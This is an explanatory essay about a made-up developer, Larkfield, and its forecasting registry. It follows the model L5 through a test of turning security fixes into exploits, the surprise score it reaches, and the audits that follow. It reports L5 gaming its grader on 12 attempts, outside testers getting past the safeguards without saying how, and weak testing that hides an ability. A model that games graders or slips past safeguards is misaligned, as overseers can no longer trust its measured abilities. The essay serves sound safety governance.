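Larkfield, an invented developer, is about to train a model called L5. One ability on its list is turning newly published security fixes into attacks on companies that have not installed them. The test consists of 300 recently repaired software flaws, and the model gets two hours and $100 of computing for each. Larkfield's previous model, L4, wrote a working exploit for 6% of them. Specialists set the pass mark at 20%, because a criminal could then expect a usable attack from about one fix in five.

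The registry receives these forecasts:

| Share of flaws exploited | Larkfield | Outside panel | Trend formula | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% to under 20% | 22% | 30% | 29% | 27% |
| 20% to under 40% | 7% | 16% | 10% | 11% |
| 40% or more | 1% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

The average forecast gives L5 a 13% chance of reaching the pass mark, so Larkfield does not have to prepare safeguards during training. It gives a 2% chance of scoring 40% or more, so any such score will count as a surprise. Larkfield tests ten abilities in this way. If the forecasts are sound and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most

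$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

which is within the limit of one release in five.

The rule penalizes exaggerated forecasts as well as complacent ones. Larkfield could have tried to avoid a surprise by predicting high scores. If it had put 25% on the top band and another 25% on the band below, the average chance of scoring 40% or more would have been 10%, and such a score would no longer have counted as a surprise. But the average chance of reaching the pass mark would have risen to 27%, and Larkfield would have had to build safeguards during training.

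L5 exploits 141 of the 300 flaws, or 47%. The same day, Larkfield stops giving new staff access to the model. Reviewers read all the attempts graded as successful and find that 12 fooled the grading program without attacking the software. That leaves 129, or 43%, which is still a surprise. With only 300 flaws, the model's underlying success rate could be a little under 40%, but this doesn't matter because the forecasters were predicting the score on this test.

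L4 scores only 9% with L5's tools, so better elicitation explains little of the gain. Saved copies of L5 scored 14% before a set of training exercises in exploiting software and 41% afterwards. One of Larkfield's teams had added these exercises but left them out of the file that the forecasters received, so the surprise was partly a failure to share information. The team had also trained L5 on two related skills that were not on the list of abilities, and Larkfield now tests those too.

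For the danger check, specialists find that L5 usually takes less than two hours to produce an exploit, while many companies take weeks to install a fix. With Larkfield's existing safeguards on, L5 succeeds on only 3 of the 300 flaws. But outside testers take a week to find a way around the safeguards, and L5 then succeeds on 96 flaws, or 32%. Anyone able to repeat their method would have access to an ability well above the pass mark.

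On the fifteenth working day, Larkfield decides to give L5 only to organisations that maintain widely used software. It will consider a general release once outside testers have spent two weeks attacking improved safeguards without producing an exploit for any of the 300 flaws. That would suggest a success rate below 1% for the methods they tried, though not for methods nobody has thought of.

An accurate forecast does not excuse a developer from dealing with a danger, but it reduces the delay in releasing a model. If the forecasters had known about the exercises and predicted a score of about 43%, L5 would have faced the same danger check, but Larkfield would have started on the safeguards months earlier and might have released the model on time.

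After four releases, the registry has 40 of these forecasts and three surprises. Sound forecasts would produce 0.8 surprises on average, and the chance of three or more would be below 5% if the results were independent. The registry asks Larkfield for complete training plans and tells all the forecasters to allow for larger errors.

### When weak testing hides the ability

The rule fails if Larkfield's testers do a poor job of bringing out what L5 can do. Suppose they use clumsy prompts and let most attempts end after twenty minutes, although the budget allows two hours. L5 then exploits 54 flaws, or 18%. That is below the pass mark and in a band the forecasters had given a 27% chance, so nobody checks the cause or the danger. Larkfield releases the model, and the forecasting record looks excellent.

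This could happen without any intention to deceive. On its policy page, Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. In 2026 it also found oversights late in its testing of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate that model.

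An auditor would find nothing wrong in the forecasts, but the logs would show that the model had used little of the allowed time. The auditor could then pick 30 of the 300 flaws at random and run L5 on them with the full budget, for at most $3,000. If L5 exploited 13 of the 30, Larkfield would have to repeat the whole test and restrict access to L5 in the meantime, because a model with a true success rate of 18% would do that well only about once in 900 such samples. The registry would also replace the old score in its records. If Larkfield had already let people download the model, the audit would be too late to contain it.
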